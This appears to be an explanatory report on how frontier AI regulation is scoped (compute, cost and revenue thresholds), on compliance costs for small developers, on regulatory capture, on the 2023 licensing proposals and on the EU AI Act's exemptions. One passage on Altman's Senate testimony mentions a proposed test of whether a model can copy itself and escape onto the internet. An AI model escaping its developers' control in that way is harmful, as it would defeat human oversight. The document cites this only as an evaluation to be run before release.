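# Why AI regulation is seen as a threat to small developers, and how regulators and AI companies have answered

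## How frontier rules are scoped and why small developers expect to be caught

Frontier AI regulation covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models can write text and software, answer questions in most fields and work through long tasks on a computer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that building one costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American companies are doing so. Since 2023, legislators in Europe and the United States have proposed, and in some places passed, rules that would make these companies test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans or report accidents.

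Sponsors of the rules usually say they are targeting only those few companies. Startups, academics and programmers who share their models freely have often seen the same rules as a threat. Who is right about a given rule depends first on which fact about a model, a company or a use its drafters chose as the trigger.

### Training, fine-tuning and release

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the parameters little by little until the outputs improve. Most frontier laws set their scope by how much computation this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations performed during training. The usual unit is the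 FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. A single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so it would need about ten thousand years to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP. Developers of the largest models use tens of thousands of chips at once.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a new purpose, such as answering questions about tax law. It costs far less than training the original model. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes about 1% of the original run's compute, and the largest case they knew of took about 14%, leaving aside one small robotics model. A company that could never afford to train a frontier model can therefore adapt one. Lawyers and policy writers call a company that does this a downstream developer.

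The original developer also decides how to release the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters on its servers and customers pay to send requests. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can download, run and change them. Participants in the debate often call these models open-source, though that term strictly requires more, such as publishing the training code.

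### Ways to limit a rule's reach

A threshold is a simple rule for regulating whatever exceeds a set value on some measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, points out that such rules are common. American wage law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from some record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve applies extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

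**Training compute.** A compute threshold limits a rule to models trained with more than a stated number of floating-point operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used 10^26. Such a threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also costs money, and CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a 2023 paper from a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that a threshold set among the most compute-intensive models would automatically exempt smaller developers.

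Compute measures a model's size, but it is only a rough measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Models in that family improve when they use more compute while answering, and *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that existing thresholds don't count this compute at all. Most defenders of compute thresholds now claim only that they work as a first filter for choosing which models to study more closely.

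**Training cost.** A rule can set its threshold in dollars instead of compute. The final version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, set thresholds of both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost. A dollar threshold exempts cheap models without further legislation, but developers pay different prices for the same computing. Bommasani and colleagues also consider money harder to compare across companies than compute.

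**Company revenue or spending.** A rule can apply only to companies above a set level of annual revenue or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending threshold, and give $1 billion a year on AI research and development as an example. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do, and that a high enough threshold clearly excludes startups. Bommasani and colleagues are warier of judging companies by size. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic looked fairly small by head count in 2025, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model. A giant company in another industry, meanwhile, might fall under a general size threshold merely for experimenting with AI. Recent American bills and laws define a large frontier developer as a company that passes both a compute threshold and a size test, such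 as $500 million in annual revenue. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued for this kind of size test on behalf of startups.

**Capability.** Legislators could regulate models that do well on tests of dangerous skills, such as finding security holes in software. Of the possible triggers, this comes closest to what worries them. But developers get the results only after training, so nobody knows beforehand whether the rule applies, and a company can choose easy tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a trigger would reward developers for not investigating their models' dangerous properties. A small developer would also have to pay for the tests just to learn that it was exempt.

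A use-based rule applies to what someone does with AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans, whatever model is involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such rules are often more onerous than rules based on the model, because they cover many more firms. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system with a "material impact" on access to things like jobs, insurance and banking. Small businesses, as defined by federal rules, would have been exempt. On their reading, an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both documents, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

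### Compliance costs that do not shrink with the company

A compliance cost is the money a company spends to meet a rule, on lawyers, paperwork and audits, or loses through delay. Much of it depends little on the company's size. A safety plan takes about as long to write for a product with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. A hypothetical rule that costs $400,000 a year, the pay of two or three engineers, would take 0.08% of revenue at a company that brings in $500 million a year and 40% at one that brings in $1 million.

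Some compliance costs grow with the business. A company with ten powerful models has more to test than a company with one weak model, and will surely pay more in total. The argument still holds if part of the cost is fixed and that part is large relative to a small company's income. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) applies the argument to rules against discriminatory AI, and says that if legislators scope these rules badly, large providers will find compliance disproportionately easy and the rules will entrench them.

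The fixed-cost argument, though strong against a rule with no size test, is rather weak against one with a high revenue threshold. On the same figures, if the threshold were $500 million, the company with $1 million in revenue would pay nothing, and a company just above the threshold would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue. Compliance would have to cost that larger company $5 million a year to reach 1%.

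Under a size test, developers still have to work out whether a rule applies to them. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) looked at how people who publish models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, refer to the EU's AI Act. A few argued, for varying reasons, that the Act did not apply to them. One mistook an indicative compute figure in the European Commission's non-binding guidelines for a threshold in the Act itself, and concluded that the model was not a general-purpose model under the Act. Even if that conclusion was correct, it did not show that the Act imposed no duties, because other duties can arise from how people use a model.

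Vague rules make this worse. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with high-level principles for frontier developers and write detailed rules later, when they understand the risks better. It explicitly assumes that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. A company with a legal department probably can, but a five-person startup can't, which is a reason to keep such startups clearly outside the scope.

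### What the EU's data protection law did to small firms

Opponents of AI rules often point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect in May 2018. It applies to nearly every organisation that handles such data, and its requirements vary only slightly with size. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees get some relief from record-keeping, and those that process data "on a large scale" must carry out a formal impact assessment. Heim and Koessler note that member states have set different numerical thresholds for "large scale". Economists have found that the GDPR's short-run effects were bad for small firms.

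*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture deals for EU and American technology firms before and after GDPR took effect. The number of weekly deals for EU firms fell 17.6% relative to American firms, and the average amount raised per deal fell 39.6%. The comparison helps control for worldwide market swings, but it can't separate lost investment from money that investors moved to the United States or held back for a few months until they understood the law.

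The main evidence on apps comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), in which Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to GDPR and find that the arrival of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimate a long-run loss to consumers of about a third. The fall in new apps is more worrying than the exits, because many of the apps that left had few users. The attribution to GDPR relies heavily on timing, because the law affected every part of the worldwide app store at least somewhat.

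*Privacy and Market Concentration*, a 2023 paper by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, audience measurement and other technology. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15% for EU visitors. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers and drop the rest, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining relative share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

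These percentages can't be applied to frontier rules. GDPR covered small firms directly and restricted the use of personal data, which many apps and advertising firms relied on for revenue. A law that requires a safety plan from companies with $500 million in revenue does neither. GDPR is much more comparable to a use-based AI law with a weak exemption for small firms. One effect does carry over to frontier rules, though, and the website study shows it best: customers who are nervous about a law choose a supplier they trust to comply, usually a large one. A bank buying AI software might ask a startup for the same safety documents that the law requires only from the startup's largest competitor.

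### Fixed thresholds and cheaper computing

An exemption based on a fixed FLOP threshold may not last, because reaching the threshold costs less as the price of a FLOP falls. Suppose, again for illustration, that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. In an hour it performs 4 × 10^14 × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then needs about 69.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million and take nearly five months on 20,000 chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much, about $14 million.

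| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $13.9 million | $138.9 million |
| $1.00 (one halving) | $6.9 million | $69.4 million |
| $0.50 (two halvings) | $3.5 million | $34.7 million |

Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimates of $7 million and $70 million are about half the figures in the top row. They assumed that renting an Nvidia H100 costs $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and their totals imply more useful work from each chip than the top row does. Neither calculation includes salaries or the cost of experiments before the final run.

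Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. At that pace, the price of the same performance would halve twice in about three and a half years. The estimate is based on purchase prices, which rental prices may not follow closely. The gains have also been uneven, with almost none until the middle of 2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as a new generation of chips took over. Still, a well-funded startup could plausibly take on a $35 million training run, and a group of universities could plausibly take on one at $3.5 million.

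By then a model of that size would be far behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow more than 200-fold in another three and a half years. A fixed compute threshold would then newly cover developers whose models were not the kind legislators had in mind.

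Forecasts also suggest that many more models will cross the thresholds. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects total spending on computing and divides it among models of different sizes in the pattern seen from 2017 to 2023. It starts from April 2025, when about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. For the end of 2028, its 90% ranges are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The count will rise, but the pace is quite uncertain, since Epoch AI's less and more expansive scenarios for 2027 range from about 10 models to about 80.

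These forecasts count models, but small developers worry about which companies the rules will cover. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, from only twelve companies. Half were large companies with other major businesses, such as Google, Meta and Huawei, and half were specialised AI firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Kumar and Manning describe three of the specialised firms, xAI, Inflection and Mistral, as relative newcomers. A growing count might mean that the rule covers many new developers or that the same dozen have released more models, and the forecasts don't show which.

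Legislators can respond by giving someone the power to raise the threshold from time to time, as the EU has done with the Commission. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*), but by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Legislators could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, so that it moves automatically. Kumar and Manning find that a rule for every model within a factor of ten of that run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend.

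Both remedies have drawbacks. Cheaper chips don't make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP any less capable, so a regulator who raises the threshold to help small developers accepts more risk from the models it exempts. Heim and Koessler describe how better training methods favor a lower threshold, because the same compute yields more capability, but also a higher one, because developers with less money can reach that capability. A dollar test has the same problem, since under a combined test of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, the run in the table is covered at $2 per chip-hour and exempt at $1, though the model is identical.

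### Open weights and the loss of control

A company that runs a closed model can monitor it for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this with copies that others have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, including to remove safeguards, and the developer may never find out.

Whether a rule threatens such a developer therefore depends on the duty it imposes as well as the threshold. The developer can test a model before release, but can't shut down copies on other people's machines or report accidents that no one has told it about. Bommasani and colleagues find the same problem with thresholds based on a model's effect on the public, because developers of open models may not have the data to measure it. Liability worries these developers most, because a court might hold them responsible for what a stranger's modified version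 did.

How a law treats fine-tuning determines how far it reaches beyond the original developer. If it adds the compute used for the original training to the compute used for fine-tuning, a downstream developer who spent a few thousand dollars could legally count as the developer of a frontier model. Heim and Koessler advise counting only the original training run. They argue that measuring again for each adapted version would be extremely burdensome and would greatly increase the number of people regulated.

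A rule that exempts small developers can still hurt them by regulating the companies whose models they build on. The largest of the open-weight models on Epoch AI's list came from Meta, which any size test would cover. If legal risk led such a company to stop publishing its models' parameters, startups that build on them would have to pay for a closed model or use an older open one.

Supporters of regulation draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, they think the last chance to find a dangerous ability is before release, whoever the developer is. On that view, a broad exemption for these models leaves out some of those that most need checking.

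### The suspicion of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by a regulated company to serve its own interest, for example by burdening competitors. The economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the classic statement of the idea, argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new rivals. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can gain from a rule that costs it money, provided that the rule hurts its competitors more. With the figures above, a large company would willingly pay $400,000 a year if the rule kept out startups that would otherwise have taken $1 million a year from its profits.

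The theory can be true even if nobody is lying. Bruce Yandle, also in 1983, described the coalition behind American laws against Sunday liquor sales as bootleggers and Baptists. The Baptists believed in the ban, the bootleggers sold more because of it, and both helped the laws pass. A company may likewise sincerely fear dangerous AI and profit from that fear, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

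Regulatory capture is likely in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that favour it, all of which AI has: rapid innovation, an industry that knows much more than its regulators, and concentrated resources. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, largely the dominant companies.

Research on how the AI industry exerts influence only partly supports the startups' account. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about capture in American AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews and advocacy in 13. The experts worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided regulation, rather than rules so heavy that only the largest companies could comply. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) matched news coverage of large international AI events to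 27 known patterns of corporate influence. Interviews and news reports can show which methods companies use, but they are poor evidence of whether a particular statute favours the companies that asked for it.

Who bears the costs under a rule is a better guide to whether large companies support it to hold back smaller competitors. A licence that every developer must obtain before training a model would burden newcomers most, so a large company that asked for one would deserve that suspicion. Critics have voiced it about OpenAI and Anthropic. A law that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue puts its direct costs on the large companies. A startup could still distrust their support for it, because legislators may lower the threshold later or another state may copy the duties without the exemption.

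## The 2023 proposals to license powerful AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Because companies must obtain a licence before they act, a government that issues licences decides who may compete as well as which products are safe. Altman said small companies and open-source developers should be exempt. Many investors and programmers still concluded that OpenAI, the market leader, wanted the government to hold back its rivals.

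### Altman's testimony

On 16 May, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed three (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The government would set safety tests that models must pass before release, such as a check on whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

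Senator Jon Ossoff asked what threshold the law should use. Altman answered that training compute was the easiest measure, though the figure would have to change as algorithms improved, and that he would prefer a threshold based on capability. He gave no number. Pressed for examples, he suggested helping to create new biological agents, or influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs. The second example was hard to reconcile with an exemption for small developers, because a threshold based on persuasion might have covered models already in use, including cheap ones. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had called the ability of models to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns, and Marcus had cited an unpublished study in which chatting with opinionated language models changed people's views.

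Altman told Senator Peter Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few others in the lead, and that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects. He added that smaller developers would still have to "comply with things", because a smaller model can also cause great harm, but he never said what those things were. Marcus spoke next at the same hearing and named regulatory capture as a danger, with rules so heavy that they keep out "the little players".

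Altman's answer on market concentration probably strengthened the view that licensing would threaten small developers. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it worried him that so few companies might control the technology. Altman saw danger in it but also a benefit, because a government would have fewer companies to watch closely. Not all large companies agreed with him about licensing. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, which was IBM's long-standing position.

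Some journalists told their readers about the exemption. Gorrell, in *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing*, reported the same day that the scheme would ideally cover companies like Google and OpenAI and leave out smaller, open-source models. GeekWire (2023) also reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models. Critics who followed the coverage could have known about the promise and still distrusted it.

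Altman's written submissions were less specific. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked for licensing or registration above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", with no exemption for startups beyond what that phrase implies. In June, answering the senators' follow-up questions in *Questions for the Record* (2023), he limited the request to future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. But he listed as "open questions" the two matters most important to small developers: how to define the covered models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms unnecessarily.

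### Where the written proposals drew the line

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit projects building AI far more capable than any existing system. They wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies, and thought that strict rules for weak models would distract from the strong ones. This is a sensible reason for an exemption, and it makes the promise more believable. But they gave no figure or test for the threshold, so a developer could not check which side of it a planned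 model would fall on.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out how a government might regulate models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, academics, and policy researchers, and not all endorsed every claim. They considered licences justified only for the highest-risk activities, and thought that licensing the models then available might burden developers excessively. They also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. In an appendix, they suggested a blanket exemption, at first, for models trained with fewer than about 10^26 FLOP. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost close to $100 million or more in computing alone. They wrote that a clear exemption was crucial to avoid overburdening small and academic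 developers.

In the same appendix, Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that someone could download an open model trained just below the threshold and train it further until it crossed the threshold. To prevent this, they suggested minimal requirements for releasing open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute (10^25 or 10^24 FLOP). By their own estimate, these runs would cost about $10 million and $1 million, and a startup with ordinary venture funding could afford the smaller one. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested lowering the threshold over time to keep up with better algorithms.

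"Frontier AI Regulation", written partly by employees of the companies being criticised, acknowledged much of the critics' argument about competition. It said that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and that officials who depend on industry expertise may end up favouring industry. It recommended subsidies for smaller organisations and powers to act against abuse of market dominance.

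### The critics' case

Opposition grew louder after President Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. The Press Herald reported that within days, investors, chief executives of midsize software companies and open-source advocates were describing the large companies' support for regulation as a ploy to lock in their lead. Their complaint combined several claims that have to be judged on different evidence.

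Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI laboratory, thought the risks were exaggerated. He told reporters that he had "a hard time seeing how humanity could go extinct" and that such fears gave governments an excuse to pass regulation. If he was right, licensing to prevent extinction would serve no purpose, even if it did not harm competition. But the case for licences also rested on other dangers. Anderljung and colleagues gave examples such as a model helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They agreed that no general-purpose model yet appeared to have abilities that dangerous, so the dispute was largely about what future models would be able to do.

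Others attacked the companies' motives. In posts on X that October, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture. Andreessen Horowitz made the charge more broadly the following year. Both inferred intent from who stood to gain, without producing direct evidence of it. The same inference can be made about them, since Meta was giving away its Llama models and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups.

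Altman's later conduct is the best evidence of his motive, but it is ambiguous. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported that in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Fortune (2025) described a hearing devoted to beating China, before a largely friendly audience. OpenAI would have had reason to keep asking for licences whether it was counting on them to shut out rivals or sincerely thought them vital to public safety, so the change fits neither explanation well. Perhaps OpenAI adjusted its position to a new government.

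The argument that regulation hurts small developers does not depend on anyone's motives. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, warned governments not to "anoint winners" with rules that only the largest firms can satisfy. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued that reporting to the government would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. His firm sent Biden a protest letter signed by the heads of the startups Replit and Mistral and of Shopify, a large e-commerce company.

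People who favour strict oversight have taken this argument seriously. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, acknowledges several analyses in which approval rules concentrate development in large organisations. It calls this "a shallow challenge" because a scheme limited to the largest projects of the largest firms would affect few small firms, and subsidies paid from user fees could help new entrants. This dismisses the problem too quickly, because a subsidy that pays for an application can't make up for the months a new company and its investors spend waiting to learn whether it will be approved. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) is more cautious, and concedes that rules built around a bottleneck in AI development could artificially concentrate the industry and invite regulatory capture.

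This was the critics' strongest argument against a broad licence, but a weak one against the executive order that provoked many of them. The order's reporting requirement for general-purpose models started at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, far more than a small company could afford. Casado's fear for small companies had some basis only in the longer run, because the order let the Commerce Department change the threshold.

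### Low thresholds in two advocacy proposals

OpenAI could speak only for its own proposals. Other supporters of licensing wanted to start much lower.

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it section by section in *RTFB*. Developers of systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would initially have had no duties. Above that line, a developer would have had to register its training plan with a new federal agency, test the model every month, and stop training if it scored 80% on any of several benchmarks. "High-concern" systems, those with dangerous capabilities or near the frontier, would have required separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the model's parameters, and its release.

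Critics had complained that an earlier draft, which had no tiers, covered too much. One of its drafters, giving a personal view, replied that the broad definition determined which models the agency would have authority over, and that far fewer would face restrictions. The drafter said the definition had to include some harmless models because nobody can predict a model's exact capabilities before training, but a fast track would let them through. The drafter also expected that the proposal would not affect the vast majority of developers outside the large laboratories, except those building on the laboratories' models. The group wanted to leave existing open models alone but stop future ones from advancing the frontier. It dropped a criterion based on training data after objections, and its 2024 bill included the tiers the drafter had promised.

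By a rough calculation, the limit of 10^24 FLOP fell between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. The 70-billion-parameter model was the largest version of Llama 2, released in 2023, and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit. Llama 3 came out nine days after the bill. Its 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the limit. Many startups were building products on models of this kind.

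Registration and monthly tests would probably have been a bearable nuisance for a startup training its own model just above the threshold. The permits were a bigger threat. The agency would have scored applicants partly on their resources and reputation, and Mowshowitz, who was sympathetic to much of the bill, thought this could lock out newcomers. It would also have scored plans to monitor a released model and shut it down if necessary, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. But the bill charged no application fees for research or open-source projects, offered support for small businesses, and required only a form of less than two pages for specialised systems such as fraud detection and weather forecasting. Mowshowitz still thought the 10^24 threshold was too low.

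PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, proposed a much lower threshold. It wanted an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size, and gave 1 billion parameters as an example. It argued that developers can't tell in advance which model will turn out to be dangerous, so someone should check before training begins. But OpenAI's GPT-2, released in full in 2019, already had 1.5 billion parameters. At a common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with 1 billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. One chip of the kind assumed in the earlier cost table could do this in about 83 hours. Renting it at $2 an hour would cost about $166, so the rule would have covered university students.

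| Proposal | Threshold | Requirement above it | Computing cost at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26 FLOP | Safety standards, possibly a licence | $139 million |
| Center for AI Policy | 10^24 FLOP | Registration and monthly tests | $1.4 million |
| PauseAI | 1 billion parameters | Approval before training | About $170 |

No legislature adopted either group's threshold, and neither group spoke for OpenAI. But a founder who feared that "licensing powerful AI" might include a small company's model could cite published proposals that would have included one.

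### The Homeland Security board and "Little Tech"

In late April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and IBM, along with civil rights leaders, academics, public officials and executives from companies such as Delta Air Lines. Meta, the largest American publisher of open-weight models, was not on the board.

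Two investors at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) responded in *The Wall Street Journal* that none of the board's 22 members represented startups, which the investors called "little tech", and that the smallest organisation on the board was worth around $1 billion. They wrote that safety was the public argument for regulation, but that its "true purpose" was to suppress open-source software and startups. They cited the precedent of Microsoft, whose leaders had questioned the security of the free Linux operating system when it threatened Windows.

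The firm had fair reason to complain about the board's membership and ask for a seat, because a board that advises on AI security could have used someone who builds products on open models. The op-ed's larger claim went well beyond the evidence, since the board could only give advice, not license anyone. The investors also described every AI company on the board as a public advocate of stronger rules for AI models, though IBM had told the Senate that it preferred rules for how AI is used. In July 2024 the firm's founders published a manifesto called *The Little Tech Agenda*, and the investors' label "Little Tech" became the usual name for startups as a political interest. The venture capital firm, which had billions of dollars, could use the term to argue on behalf of small companies, some of which it partly owned.

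### Why the assurance failed to persuade critics

OpenAI stood by its promise. When the executive order drew protests, a spokesperson pointed reporters to a post in which Altman supported rules for established companies working on powerful models and urged governments not to damage competition. OpenAI later asked for minimal additional burdens on most developers and open-source models, and more recently called for a federal framework that does not entrench incumbents.

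However, a company can't bind a legislature, and no bill in 2023 contained the exemption for startups. Small developers had to trust that a future Congress would set a high threshold and that an agency would keep it high. The assurance came from a competitor that had itself described the details as unsettled.

Many founders wanted their companies to grow, and even a firm exemption for small companies would not have covered them once they did. The Andreessen Horowitz investors argued that the requirements would begin "at the point when an open model becomes a competitive threat". An exemption that ends there does little for a company that hopes to challenge OpenAI in three years, or for its investors, whose returns depend on the few companies that become large. Supporters of licensing could reply that a company able to train a frontier model can also afford to test it. That is a good answer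 to concerns about cost, but not to concerns about delay or an agency's power to refuse a license.

It is unclear how many developers shared these doubts. Casado called AI engineers who want to build without interference "the silent majority", but he offered no survey to support this. The people who spoke up in 2023 were mostly investors, prominent researchers and chief executives.

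## The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source and small providers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates developers of large AI models regardless of their revenue or number of employees. It helps small developers mainly by requiring less paperwork for open-source models. Lawmakers settled these terms in December 2023, after a dispute in which the French, German and Italian governments argued on behalf of European startups.

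### The dispute of late 2023

The first draft of the Act, from 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use. After ChatGPT's success, lawmakers added rules for the models behind such products, then known as foundation models and called general-purpose AI models in the Act. The European Parliament wanted rules for all these models. Spain, which was negotiating on behalf of the member states, proposed stricter requirements for the most powerful ones.

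In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy came out against putting any such rules in the law. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the reversal to pressure from national AI companies. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting on 9 November two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. Companies that broke the code would at first have faced no sanctions.

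The national companies were Mistral, a Paris startup founded that spring, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg. Both had influential supporters. Fortune (2023) noted that the industrial giants SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha, and that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, led Mistral's lobbying. President Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024).

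France, Germany and Italy also objected to an earlier plan to make the code binding only on major providers, most of them American. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported their concern that customers might then trust smaller European providers less. This is a reasonable worry, given how websites chose their suppliers after GDPR, but a small company that wanted that trust could have signed the code voluntarily while the law bound the large ones. The argument therefore supports opening the code to startups but does little to justify exempting large providers such as OpenAI from binding rules.

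Critics noted that the three governments' plan could also benefit large technology companies. Fortune pointed out that under the plan, the rules could have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. TIME reported that large technology companies, mostly American, had lobbied to weaken the Act throughout its development, and that the three governments were now making similar demands.

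The criticism grew in February 2024, eleven weeks after the political agreement, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and an investment of €15 million. Mistral released its best model that day without publishing the parameters. Some members of the European Parliament felt that the talk of European champions had served an American company. The deal is an example of how quickly a startup's interests can change after a government has made policy around them. However, the stake was small, and the timing doesn't show that Microsoft was behind Mistral's lobbying.

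Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that kept binding rules and added a threshold for the strictest ones. Chun and colleagues describe the threshold, 10^25 FLOP, as a reported compromise between the Parliament and the Commission, one of which wanted 10^24 and the other 10^26. The choice mattered to companies like Mistral. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and no known model was above 10^26.

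### Duties for all general-purpose models

The Act puts duties on a model's "provider", usually the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. The provider of any general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator
- give usable information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
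- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, without setting a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An unusually versatile model trained with less compute may also qualify, but a model that exceeds the threshold and can only transcribe speech, for example, does not.

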